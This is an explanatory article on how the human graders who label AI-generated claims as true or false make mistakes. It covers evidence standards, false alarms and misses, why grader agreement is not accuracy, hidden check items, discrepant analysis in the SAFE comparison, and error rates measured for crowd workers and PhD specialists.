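# When the human fact-checkers grading AI truthfulness are themselves wrong

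## How people grade the truth of AI answers, and the two ways they can be wrong

Researchers usually measure how often an AI system's statements are true by asking people to check them. A grader reads a statement, looks for evidence and labels it true or false. Graders may be crowd workers, specialists, journalists or professional fact-checkers. Developers use their labels to calculate published error rates, rank models and train new ones. Graders sometimes label a true statement false or a false one true.

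Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, wrote a biography of Zamfir Arbore, a Romanian political activist who died in 1933. The biography correctly stated that Arbore had belonged to the staff of *Românul*, a Bucharest newspaper. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had hired freelance fact-checkers to compare biographies like this one with English Wikipedia, and one of them labelled the claim not supported. Wikipedia's page about the newspaper supports the claim, but Arbore's own page does not mention the job. When the researchers rechecked a sample of such labels, they classed this one as a grader's mistake.

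Min and colleagues score a biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. If Wikipedia supports 31 of a biography's 40 claims, the correct score is 77.5%. A grader who mistakenly marks one of those 31 claims as unsupported lowers the score to 75%. One such error barely changes the average over many biographies, but frequent errors of this kind would make it too low.

A single label can matter more in training. Developers can turn verdicts on claims into a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two designs. In the first, the reward rises and falls with the share of supported claims, so one wrong label changes it only a little. The second is pass or fail, and any factual inconsistency fails the whole answer. If the checker wrongly decides that one claim in a biography of 40 true claims contradicts the evidence, the biography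 fails, and training steers the model away from an accurate answer. Both designs use automatic checkers, but a human verdict would have the same effect.

### From an answer to a score

Grading starts with choosing questions, which limits what the score can describe. Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from different levels of fame and regions of the world, and asked each model for their biographies. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) drew 85 questions at random from a collection based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, then got two answers to each from a pool of eleven models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took sentences from real conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. A model that does well on biographies may do badly on medical rumours,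 the largest topic in the Japanese set.

An answer usually mixes true and false statements, so the next step is to split it into claims, each short enough to be right or wrong as a whole. Min and colleagues had a language model draft the claims and people correct them. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia, which listed three television shows, became eight claims. The grader found support for her appearance in one of the shows but not the other two. A single verdict on the whole sentence would have hidden that difference.

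Splitting an answer into claims can separate a claim from the name or date it depends on. Niwa and colleagues therefore use software that replaces pronouns with names and restores missing times and causes before a grader sees the claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which deals with long AI-written research reports, avoids the problem by keeping sentences whole. The drawback is a harsh rule that counts a whole sentence as contradicted if any part of it is.

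Then someone has to look for evidence. Jain and colleagues let graders do their own research online. Niwa and colleagues limited graders in advance to a list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. They left out two fact-checking sites because an article there might already contain the verdict. For each claim, a search returned up to ten pages from the list. Three graders worked from the same pages, and each recorded the link and the passage behind their verdict. These records make it much easier for someone else to check the verdicts later.

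The grader then picks a label. In the Japanese project the main choices were supported, refuted and not enough information. The graders judged each claim as of a stated date, because a claim about who runs a company, for example, could be true when the grader checked it and false a month later. One model had written that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. The graders found a passage stating that users currently pay nothing, so they labeled the claim refuted as of 15 February 2026.

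When several people grade the same claim, someone has to merge their labels into a reference label, the verdict treated as correct in the dataset. Jain and colleagues use the majority label from three specially trained graders. Niwa and colleagues rank "supported" and "refuted" above "not enough information", so one grader who found a relevant passage overrules two who found nothing. This makes sense if graders usually err by not searching thoroughly enough, but it also lets one grader's careless reading of a passage decide the label. When graders disagree between "supported" and "refuted", the majority decides, and two other people discuss any cases that remain unresolved.

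The last step is to calculate a score. The simplest score is precision, the number of supported claims $S$ divided by the total number of claims $n$. Precision alone favours a model that writes very little, so some scores add recall. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets a target of $K$ supported claims and defines recall as $S/K$, capped at 1. The two are usually combined into F1, their harmonic mean. For the imagined Arbore biography, with 31 supported claims out of 40 and a target of 60, precision is 0.775, recall is about 0.52 and F1 is 0.62. The one mistaken label lowers F1 to 0.60.

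### Three standards, and why "unsupported" is not "false"

A grader can check whether a particular document supports a claim, whether a search turns up support for it, or whether it is true. These questions often have the same answer, so they are easy to confuse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a group of factuality tests, partly separates them. It has one test for answers based on a given document and others for answers that draw on a model's own knowledge or on a search tool.

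Min and colleagues found a claim whose correct label depends on whether graders are asked if it is true or if Wikipedia supports it. ChatGPT wrote that Hibo Wardere, a Somali-born campaigner in Britain against female genital mutilation (FGM), published a memoir called *Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today*. When they checked, English Wikipedia did not mention the book, but Google Books did.

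| Standard | What decides it | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by a given source | English Wikipedia | Not supported |
| Supported by what a search finds | The web, including Google Books | Supported |
| True in the world | Whether she published the book | True |

The grader was right to write "not supported", because the instructions named Wikipedia as the source and Wikipedia had nothing on the book. A reader who took the label to mean "false" would be mistaken. In Arbore's case, Wikipedia did have the evidence, but it was on the newspaper's page and the grader missed it. The label was wrong because the instructions allowed any page of English Wikipedia. It would have been right if they had allowed only Arbore's own page.

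A source can also support something false. One Wikipedia passage said the film *Kick* won its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, several debut awards, but a table showed that he had won only one. Huang and colleagues raise the same worry about citations in research reports, since a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Their "supported" label therefore requires that no equally credible source contradict any part of the sentence. That is probably as close to "true in the world" as a grader can get, because graders can judge only from evidence.

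The instructions also have to cover claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Min and colleagues use one label, "not supported", both for claims that Wikipedia contradicts and for claims it does not mention. Jain and colleagues gave graders separate labels for inaccurate, unsupported and disputed sentences, then counted all three as inaccurate in the analysis. Under their instructions, a claim also counts as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, so a grader who finds no evidence either way could choose "accurate" or "unsupported". Huang and colleagues also define inconclusive and contradictory separately but merge them for scoring.

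Counting unverified claims as false is convenient, and it can be defensible if the aim is to reward only what a model can back up, but every failed search then lowers the score just as a falsehood would. The human check in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) uses a separate category for unclear cases. Graders judge the web evidence and the Wikipedia evidence separately, and choose "cannot tell from evidence" when a passage is too vague, covers only part of the claim or concerns another person of the same name. Readers of a published error rate need to know whether graders had this third option and how those verdicts were counted.

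Missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim. Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye, but her Wikipedia page does not mention the film, and the film's page does not mention her. Such omissions are a fair reason to doubt a notable role in a well-documented film, but a poor reason to doubt that someone held a minor job at a nineteenth-century newspaper.

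### False alarms and misses

Once the standard is fixed, a grader can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a true claim that the grader labels false, as with Arbore. A miss is a false claim that the grader labels true, as would have happened if someone had accepted the ambulance fee. The table shows how an invented grader labels 100 claims, 80 of them true.

| | Grader labels it true | Grader labels it false | Total |
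|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 72 correct | 8 false alarms | 80 |
| Claim is false | 5 misses | 15 caught | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of false claims that the grader catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The grader also raises false alarms on 8 of the 80 true claims, or 10%. Overall, the grader is right on 87 of the 100 claims, but overall accuracy can be high even when detection is poor. A grader who labelled every claim true without reading it would be right on 80, with a detection rate of zero.

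The two mistakes move a model's score in opposite directions. This grader reports that 23% of the claims are false when 20% are. If the grader had marked three more false claims as true, the reported percentage would be exactly right, even though 16 of the 100 labels would be wrong. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are correct, and anyone who trains a model on those labels would be training it on all 16 mistakes.

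As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the errors a grader flags. Suppose the same grader checks 100 claims from a better model, only 5 of them false. The grader will catch about 4 of those and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, so most of the model's apparent errors are now true statements, even though the grader's error rates haven't changed.

### Mistakes that more graders fix, and mistakes they don't

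Taking a majority vote among several graders tends to correct random errors, because those errors are scattered across different claims. If three graders each mislabel 10% of claims independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But independence is a strong assumption. If all three graders open Arbore's page and stop there, they will make the same mistake, and the majority label will be wrong. A mistake that most graders make on the same kind of claim is called a systematic error.

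Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break a grader's error into parts, using a model from survey research and psychological testing:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of claim $j$, which every grader faces, $\rho_i$ is the steady tendency of grader $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever went wrong on occasion $t$. In their illustration, graders judge claims twice. A grader without medical knowledge shows a steady tendency by twice rejecting the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, which a better-informed colleague accepts both times. A grader who correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it the next time, has had a lapse. Their example of shared difficulty is the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, which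 a careful person might well call unverifiable.

Adding graders helps correct errors caused by lapses, and also those caused by personal tendencies if the graders differ from one another. If nobody in the pool knows any medicine, for example, errors on medical questions become systematic. Adding graders does little when they all find a question difficult; better evidence or clearer instructions are more promising.

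Graders sometimes disagree without either being wrong. Min and colleagues looked at claims on which two of their graders had differed, and found some that were ambiguous. One was whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, given that he produced one music video. Another was whether a building was the first certified green building in Edmonton, given that it was the first project there to achieve the gold level of LEED, a certificate for green building. Careful people can answer either way. Graders also split over whether the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, but that was a plain fact they could have found in a table on the England team's page.

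*VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate errors from honest variation in a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Graders explain each label in writing, then later judge one another's explanations as well as their own. A label is an error if the grader who gave it no longer accepts it. If graders still accept several different labels for the same item, the differences may reflect honest variation. The method works for lapses and ambiguous wording but is less useful for Arbore, because a grader who never opened the newspaper's page would probably stand by the label.

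### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model learns from human judgments to score answers. Typically, graders choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the model learns from many such choices to score the preferred kind of answer higher. It can then score answers that no person has read. Developers use the scores to train another model or, as Jain and colleagues did, to pick the best of several drafts. They use reward models largely because they are fast. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) finds even the standard automatic fact-checkers too slow to supply rewards during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly replaces live searches during training with a checklist of facts and a "truthfulness reward model". If graders regularly call one kind of true claim false, a reward model that learns from them can pick up the same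 bias and apply it to every answer it scores.

An AI judge is a language model that labels claims in place of a human grader or alongside one. Some judges use only the evidence researchers give them. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) gives its judge a single claim and a set of passages, and instructs it to use nothing else and to answer supported, contradicted or not enough information. Other judges find their own evidence. The judge that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They run it 50 times on each sentence, discard badly formatted attempts, take the most common verdict and use the share of attempts that agree with it as a measure of confidence. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with human ones. A judge that found the newspaper's page and labelled the Arbore claim supported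 would be marked wrong, because its label would differ from the human grader's.

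## How to measure a grader's error rate

To measure how often a grader is wrong, researchers need correct labels for at least some claims from a source other than the grader. The most reliable method is to include claims whose answers the researchers already know. The next best is to re-grade a random sample of finished labels with more time and better sources. Re-grading only the claims on which two graders disagree takes less work but misses all the errors the two graders share. Statistical models can estimate accuracy from the graders' labels alone, but their assumptions are hard to check. Many projects use none of these methods and instead report how often their graders agree.

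### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two graders are each right on 80% of claims and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 64% of claims (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If two other graders are also each right on 80% of claims but always make the same mistakes, they agree on every claim and are still right on only 80%. Choosing the pair with the higher agreement would therefore produce less accurate agreed labels.

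*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project in which people marking names in text tended to overlook the same hard ones, which raised their agreement.

Graders can also agree by luck, especially when most claims are true and both of them label most claims true. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

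Here $A$ is the share of claims on which the two graders agree, and $C$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned their usual mix of labels at random. If one grader labels a share $t_1$ of claims true and the other a share $t_2$, then $C = t_1 t_2 + (1-t_1)(1-t_2)$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

If half the claims are true, each grader in the independent pair labels half of them true, $C$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.36. If 80% of the claims are true, each grader labels 68% of them true, $C$ rises to 0.56 and kappa falls to 0.26, although both graders are as accurate as before. Even two independent graders who are right 90% of the time get a kappa of only about 0.25 when 95% of the claims are true. (Passonneau and Carpenter print −0.053 for that case, but they used the graders' accuracy in the formula instead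 of their agreement rate.) Kappa therefore tends to fall as AI models improve and fewer of their claims are false, although the pair with identical mistakes still has a kappa of 1.

### Hidden check items

A hidden check item is a claim with a known answer that researchers mix into a grader's work without identifying it as a check. They compare the grader's label with the known answer to count false alarms and misses directly.

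In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for test items. The answer must be as certain as possible, and the item must look like the rest of the work, because a grader who can spot the test items can be careful only on those. The study involved people choosing between AI answers, not checking facts, but both requirements also apply to fact-checking. In its online experiments, such items revealed graders' effort better than the usual attention checks in surveys.

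Huang and colleagues made such items for their study of PhD-level specialists. For the false ones, they took real sentences from AI-written research reports and added mistakes that AI models typically make, such as an invented reference, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. This saved a lot of work, because they only had to confirm that the change had made the sentence wrong. For the true ones, they chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a specific statistic, and had a language model and then a person confirm that the cited source supported them. They told the specialists that hidden tests would affect their pay, but didn't say which claims were tests. Afterwards they revealed the test items and asked the specialists to confirm the items' quality.

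This method's weakness is that claims with certain answers may be easier to grade than the rest. A cited statistic is easier to confirm than a broad statement about a field, so a grader could do well on the true claims in the test and still mark many other true claims as false. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, warns that a diagnostic test looks more accurate than it is if a study includes only very sick and very healthy people.

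#### How to mix them

Hidden items made up a quarter of the specialists' work, with four false items for every true one. That mix suits a study of misses, but a grader who labelled everything false would score 80% on it. It also leaves few true claims for measuring false alarms. The test portion of the dataset had 143 hidden items, of which 120 were false and only 23 were true.

If graders misjudged about 13% of each kind of claim, they would miss 16 of the 120 false claims and raise false alarms on 3 of the 23 true ones. The 95% interval (the range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well) would be about 8% to 21% for misses and 5% to 32% for false alarms. The dataset would therefore give a fairly good estimate of the miss rate but a very poor one of the false-alarm rate, because it has so few true claims.

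Equal numbers of true and false check items are a better default when both kinds of mistake matter. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) offers some support for this, citing a 2010 study in which a uniform distribution of check questions produced the most precise workers. An even mix also need not make the work look odd. If a grader has 400 ordinary claims, 80% of them true, adding 50 true and 50 false items lowers the share of true claims only to 74%.

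The rates of false alarms and misses should be reported separately. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) shows why. It tested AI judges on samples of claims that another judge had labeled about half supported and half unsupported. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one human grader on 80.4% of 102 claims, and its 20 disagreements were 6 false alarms and 14 misses. Against a second grader, on different claims, it had 3 false alarms and 7 misses. If the human labels were right, Grok was lenient both times.

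#### How many are enough

A grader who gets 45 of 50 items right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%. With 180 right out of 200, it narrows to about 85% to 93%. Quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the uncertainty. False alarms and misses need separate estimates, so basing each estimate on 50 items requires 50 true claims and 50 false ones.

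*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that requires far fewer items, the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. The rule comes from work on numerical estimates, such as guessing a product's price. For a grader with 400 claims, it gives 20 items, and a score of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 97%. That is enough to catch someone who is guessing, but not enough to publish an error rate. Researchers also can't save effort by reusing the same few items, because workers notice the repeats and flag them.

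Adding test items also does less to make graders try harder than standard statistics would suggest. The chance of a wrong verdict on a grader ordinarily shrinks exponentially as the number of items $n$ grows. In Liu and colleagues' model, where graders adjust their effort to the test and its bonus, the rate is only about $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 25 items to 100 cuts that figure by a little more than half.

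Researchers who cannot test each grader on enough items can pool the results and report an average for the group. They should then use many different items. If ten people label the same hard claim and are all misled in the same way, their labels are closer to one test than to ten.

### Re-grading a random sample

Hidden items test graders on claims that researchers have chosen or built. To estimate how accurate the finished labels are, researchers can re-grade a random sample. They hide the original labels and give the claims to people with more time, more expertise or better access to sources. These people can be wrong too, so their labels are only the best available approximation to the truth.

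The sample has to include claims the grader called true as well as claims it called false, because checking only the "false" labels can't find any misses. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 random claims from Perplexity's biographies that their fact-checkers had labelled "not supported", and found 3 grader mistakes, including the one about Arbore. That 10% (95% interval about 3% to 26%) is the share of "not supported" labels that were wrong, which can differ a lot from the false alarm rate. For the invented grader in the previous section, 8 of the 23 "false" labels (35%) were wrong, but the false alarm rate was only 10%.

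If a grader labels few claims false, a simple random sample will contain few of them. Researchers can instead re-grade equal numbers of claims labelled true and claims labelled false, then scale the results back up. Suppose a grader labelled 770 claims true and 230 false, and re-grading 100 from each group turns up 6 mistakes among the "true" labels and 35 among the "false" ones. Scaled up, that is about 46 misses, or false claims labelled true (6% of 770), and 80 false alarms, or true claims labelled false (35% of 230). The grader correctly labelled the other 724 or so true claims and 150 false ones, so the false alarm rate is 80 out of 804, or 10%, and the miss rate is 46 out of 196, or 23%.

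Re-graders must judge by the same standard as the original graders. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that graders using Wikipedia had labelled "not supported", and checked them against the whole web. Three had support there, including one about Hibo Wardere's memoir. A re-grader with a search engine would have counted those three labels as mistakes, even though they were correct by the Wikipedia standard.

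Some claims remain undecided even after a second look. Dropping them tends to make the graders look better or worse than they are. One option the FDA suggests for unclear test results is to calculate everything twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. For claims, that would mean counting the undecided ones first as true and then as false, and publishing both error rates.

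### Re-grading only the disputes

When two graders, or a grader and an AI judge, have labelled the same claims, one shortcut is to recheck only the claims on which they disagree, since rechecking the others seems wasteful. Medical researchers have long used this shortcut, called discrepant analysis, to evaluate diagnostic tests. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) formally defines it as comparing a new test with an imperfect older one, assuming that both are correct wherever they agree, and using a third test to settle the disagreements.

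The FDA advises against calculating error rates this way, and gives an example with 220 patients. The new test and the old one agree on 211 of them. Researchers run a highly reliable third test on the other 9, and it agrees with the new test on 8. If they correct the old results accordingly, the new test seems to be wrong about one patient. It is actually wrong about 8, because both tests were wrong about 7 of the 211 patients, who never got the third test. The correction can never lower the agreement between the two sets of results, so even settling the disagreements by coin toss would make the new test look better.

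*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports that a third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disputed cases, or 64%. The researchers wrote that this did not establish which result was correct, and they left the original results unchanged.

#### The SAFE comparison

A much-quoted claim about human fact-checkers comes from a study with the same design. In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, an AI checker that splits an answer into claims, searches Google and decides whether the results support each claim. They compared its labels with human labels that Min and colleagues had collected. VentureBeat reported that SAFE and the humans agreed on 72% of roughly 16,000 claims, and that in a sample of 100 disputes SAFE was right in 76, the humans in 19 and neither in 5. Both could be wrong because there was a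 third label, "irrelevant".

If every label that SAFE and the humans agreed on was correct, these figures give an error rate for each. They disagreed on 28% of the claims. The humans were wrong in 81% of those disputes, or about 23% of all claims (0.28 × 0.81). SAFE was wrong in 24% of them, or about 7% of all claims. Wei and colleagues called SAFE's performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, replied that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". That is a little unfair to the graders, since Min and colleagues had hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as a skill, passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. But there are stronger reasons to doubt the 23% estimate.

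The humans had worked from English Wikipedia, while the re-grading used Google Search, so some of their "mistakes" were correct under their own instructions. The check on ChatGPT's claims allows a rough estimate of how many. Graders labeled 11% of Perplexity's claims and 43% of InstructGPT's "not supported." If a web search would change 10% of those labels, that would affect between 1% and 4% of a model's claims. The different standard therefore probably does not explain most of the 23%, though the estimate is loose because it comes from 30 claims about obscure people.

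The graders' agreement with one another is more revealing. Min and colleagues had two people label a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 91% of claims. If each had been wrong on 23% of claims, independently of the other, they would have agreed on only about 65%. With two possible labels, exactly one grader is wrong in every disagreement, so the 9% of claims on which they disagreed adds 4.5 points to their average error rate. For that rate to be 23%, both graders would have to be wrong on another 18% or so of claims.

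A shared error rate that high points to something the graders had in common. It could be the restriction to Wikipedia, a habit of reading only the subject's own page, or the label "irrelevant", which they gave to 8% to 15% of claims. Under their rules, a true statement that a programme is a TV show was irrelevant if the claim that the person had appeared in it was unsupported. A checker that handled such cases differently would have disagreed with every grader who followed the rule.

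Wei and colleagues also settled the disagreements themselves, although one label in each came from their own system, SAFE. Outside referees who didn't know which label came from SAFE would have been more convincing.

Nobody re-graded the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the humans agreed. The table shows how the error rates change if both were wrong about some of those claims.

| Agreed labels that were wrong | Human error rate | SAFE error rate |
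|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 7% |
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 14% |

The gap stays at 16 points in every row because a shared mistake counts equally against both sides. The comparison is fairly good evidence that SAFE's labels matched what the referees found online more often than the human labels did, but poor evidence of how often either was wrong.

Re-grading a random 100 of the agreed claims would have helped a great deal and taken little work. If the referees had found no mistakes among them, the 95% upper limit on the share of agreed labels that were wrong would have been about 4%. The FDA considers a step like this essential for estimating error rates from a study of disputes.

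### Inferring accuracy from repeated labels

If several graders have labelled each claim, you can estimate each grader's error rates even when nobody has the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to do this from the labels alone in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different things.

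The calculation can begin by treating the majority label on each claim as correct, which gives a first estimate of each grader's rates of false alarms and misses. The next step is to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to graders with lower estimated error rates. The new probabilities give better estimates of the graders' error rates, and the process repeats until the numbers stop changing.

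The result can overrule a majority. In an example that Passonneau and Carpenter work through, restated here for fact-checking, 20% of claims are false and three graders have these error rates:

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Label on this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 75% | 40% | False |
| Grader 2 | 65% | 30% | False |
| Grader 3 | 90% | 20% | True |

If the claim is false, the chance of seeing these labels is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% of claims that are false gives 0.00975. If the claim is true, the chance is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by the 80% that are true gives 0.0768. The probability that the claim is false is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three graders called it false. It is this low because those two often label true claims false, while the third rarely misses a false claim.

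The multiplication is valid only if the graders' mistakes are independent given whether the claim is true. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states a further assumption, that a grader's response depends on an item only through its true label. For fact-checking, this would mean that all false claims are equally hard to catch, which is plainly untrue. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a simplification of reality but very useful, which seems fair for finding careless graders. If someone labels claims at random, their labels match other graders' labels only by chance, so the model gives them little or no weight.

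When graders share mistakes, the model underestimates their error rates. If three graders are each right on 80% of claims and make identical mistakes, they always agree, so the model estimates a zero error rate for all three.

Researchers often cannot detect a bad assumption from the data alone. Two graders using two labels produce three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each grader and the share of claims that are false. A third grader brings both totals to seven, which is just enough to solve for every unknown but leaves no data to test whether the graders' mistakes were independent. More graders help, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different error rates, so it recommends reporting the range of results from several models. For fact-checking, researchers can also include a few dozen claims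 with known answers and compare the model's estimates with the graders' actual mistakes.

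## How often crowd workers and specialists misjudge AI claims

In a Google DeepMind study, crowd workers judged 75% of AI-written sentences correctly, and 83% in a later wave. PhD-level specialists who checked AI research reports in their own fields got 61% of hidden test items right, but most of those items were deliberately false. These figures don't show how often graders reject true claims. Two other recent projects compared graders with each other or with an AI judge, which shows how many labels are in doubt but not which ones are wrong.

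### Crowd workers on sentences from Gemini

Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Before starting, everyone took a short tutorial and had to answer every question in a comprehension quiz correctly. The participants then did their own research online and labelled 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024.

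The annotators' individual labels matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. They worked fast, labeling about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. They were paid by the hour and asked to put quality before quantity, so they didn't have to work that fast.

The other 25% includes answers of "can't confidently assess" and a label for sentences that contain nothing to check, both of which the researchers counted as errors. People therefore probably misjudged a little less than 25% of the sentences.

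Pooling the labels helped less than expected. Each sentence had 5.5 labels on average, and the majority label was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). If five graders were each right 75% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority label would be right about 90% of the time. Even the higher published figure is well below that, so many of the mistakes must have fallen on the same sentences.

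In the later wave, unassisted graders from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time individually and 85.8% by majority vote. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Practice is a plausible explanation, but the graders also slowed down. The later wave averaged 13 sentences an hour, or 4.6 minutes each. Three of its four groups had help from an AI assistant, which tends to make people take longer, so the unassisted group was probably somewhat faster. Better graders may also have been more likely to come back. The study can't separate these explanations, so new graders may not gain seven or eight points from practice alone.

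Offering graders a bonus made little difference to their accuracy. In a middle wave, unassisted graders were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences on which the researchers' AI judge was least confident. A second group, who could earn a bonus worth an hour's pay by reaching 80% accuracy, scored 68.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. In the later wave, unassisted graders scored 74.1% on the same sentences with no bonus.

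#### The reference labels came from people too

The reference labels, which were majority verdicts from three trained graders, can be wrong too. The researchers checked some by hand and found them very accurate, but gave no error rate.

If 5% of the reference labels were wrong, the crowd workers' true accuracy in the first wave could be anywhere from about 70% to 80%. It would be 80% if they were right about every sentence that the trained graders got wrong, 70% if they made all the same mistakes as the trained graders, and about 78% if the two groups' mistakes were unrelated. Shared mistakes seem likely, since both groups were people looking for evidence about the same sentences, so errors in the reference labels could make the crowd workers look better or worse than they are.

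The researchers also don't divide the crowd workers' mistakes into false alarms and misses, so the overall figure could conceal very poor detection.

### Specialists on research reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues gave their graders much better conditions. They recruited PhD students who had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would check. The fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each specialist wrote six research questions, and three AI research tools answered them with long reports. The specialist then picked the report from each tool that they felt most confident checking. Specialists earned about $30 an hour on average and had to pass the hidden items to receive full pay.

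The experts also had more time than the crowd workers. They spent over 400 hours in total on 944 claims, and the first pass accounted for about two-thirds of the effort on the main test set. If that share holds for the rest, the first pass took about 17 minutes per claim, roughly seven times as long as the crowd workers spent on a sentence in their first wave.

The specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden items in that first pass, although they reported high confidence in their labels. (Their accuracy rose in later rounds, when they reviewed evidence from AI checkers.)

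#### What the hidden items tested

The false items were real sentences with planted mistakes, and the true ones were narrow statements with a citation. To make the mistakes realistic, Huang and colleagues first ran a pilot to catalogue the errors that AI research tools make. Some errors arise in collecting sources, such as citing the wrong paper, and others in analysing them, such as merging two separate findings into one misleading claim. The rest come from generalising too far, such as applying a result from one field to another. The researchers planted errors of all three kinds and checked each one by hand.

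About a month later, the specialists learned how each item had been made, and they then agreed with the intended label on 99.3% of the items. That is reassuring, though someone who has just learned how a sentence was altered will probably agree that it is wrong.

The specialists labeled 87 of the 143 items correctly, or 60.8%. A grader who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%, because 120 of the items were false. The specialists scored much lower, so they must have accepted many false claims.

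The specialists made 56 mistakes. Only 23 items were true, so at most 23 of the mistakes were false alarms and at least 33 were misses. The miss rate was therefore between 28% (33 of 120) and 47% (56 of 120). The false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, since the specialists may have accepted all 23 true items or rejected all of them.

The specialists' 60.8% accuracy on the hidden items may not carry over to other sets of claims, because 84% of those items were unsupported, compared with 27% of the other claims in the test set. The table shows two ways the specialists could have scored 60.8%, and how accurate they would be in each case on a set with the more typical 27% of claims unsupported.

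| True items rejected | False items accepted | Score on hidden items | Accuracy if 27% of claims are unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 23 | 54 of 120 | 60.8% | 82% |
| 12 of 23 | 44 of 120 | 60.8% | 52% |

In the first case, the specialists would do about as well as the crowd workers did in their later wave, and in the second they would be close to guessing. So the two studies together don't show that specialists are worse than crowd workers, especially since the specialists had much harder claims to check.

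The small number of specialists is another reason for caution. The test set covers 15 reports, and each specialist checked three, which implies about five specialists. If the 143 labels were independent, the 95% interval around 60.8% would run from about 53% to 68%. Labels from the same person aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Even with these caveats, the finding is worrying. Qualified people checked reports they had chosen in their own fields, with money at stake, and still missed more than a quarter of the planted errors.

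### Two researchers reading the same evidence

Crowd workers and specialists had to find evidence as well as judge it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) describes an audit in which the labellers did not have to search for evidence. The audit mainly tested VeriScore, a program that extracts claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim, they read up to ten search results and, if the claim came from a biography, up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article. They had to ignore anything they already knew. They also judged whether each claim was relevant to the user's question.

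| Question | Claims both labelled | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the web evidence support the claim? | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| Does the Wikipedia evidence support it? | 173 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Is the claim relevant to the question? | 266 | 84% | 0.54 |

The relevance labels have the highest agreement but not the highest kappa, because the two would have agreed on about 66% of them by chance, compared with 50% of the Wikipedia labels.

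None of these numbers is an accuracy rate, but if every claim has one correct label, the 22% disagreement on the web labels means the researchers' average error rate is at least 11%. That minimum would be lower if some of the claims were ambiguous. But the comparison already treats "cannot tell from evidence" and "not supported" as the same label, so the 22% doesn't include disagreements over which of those two applied.

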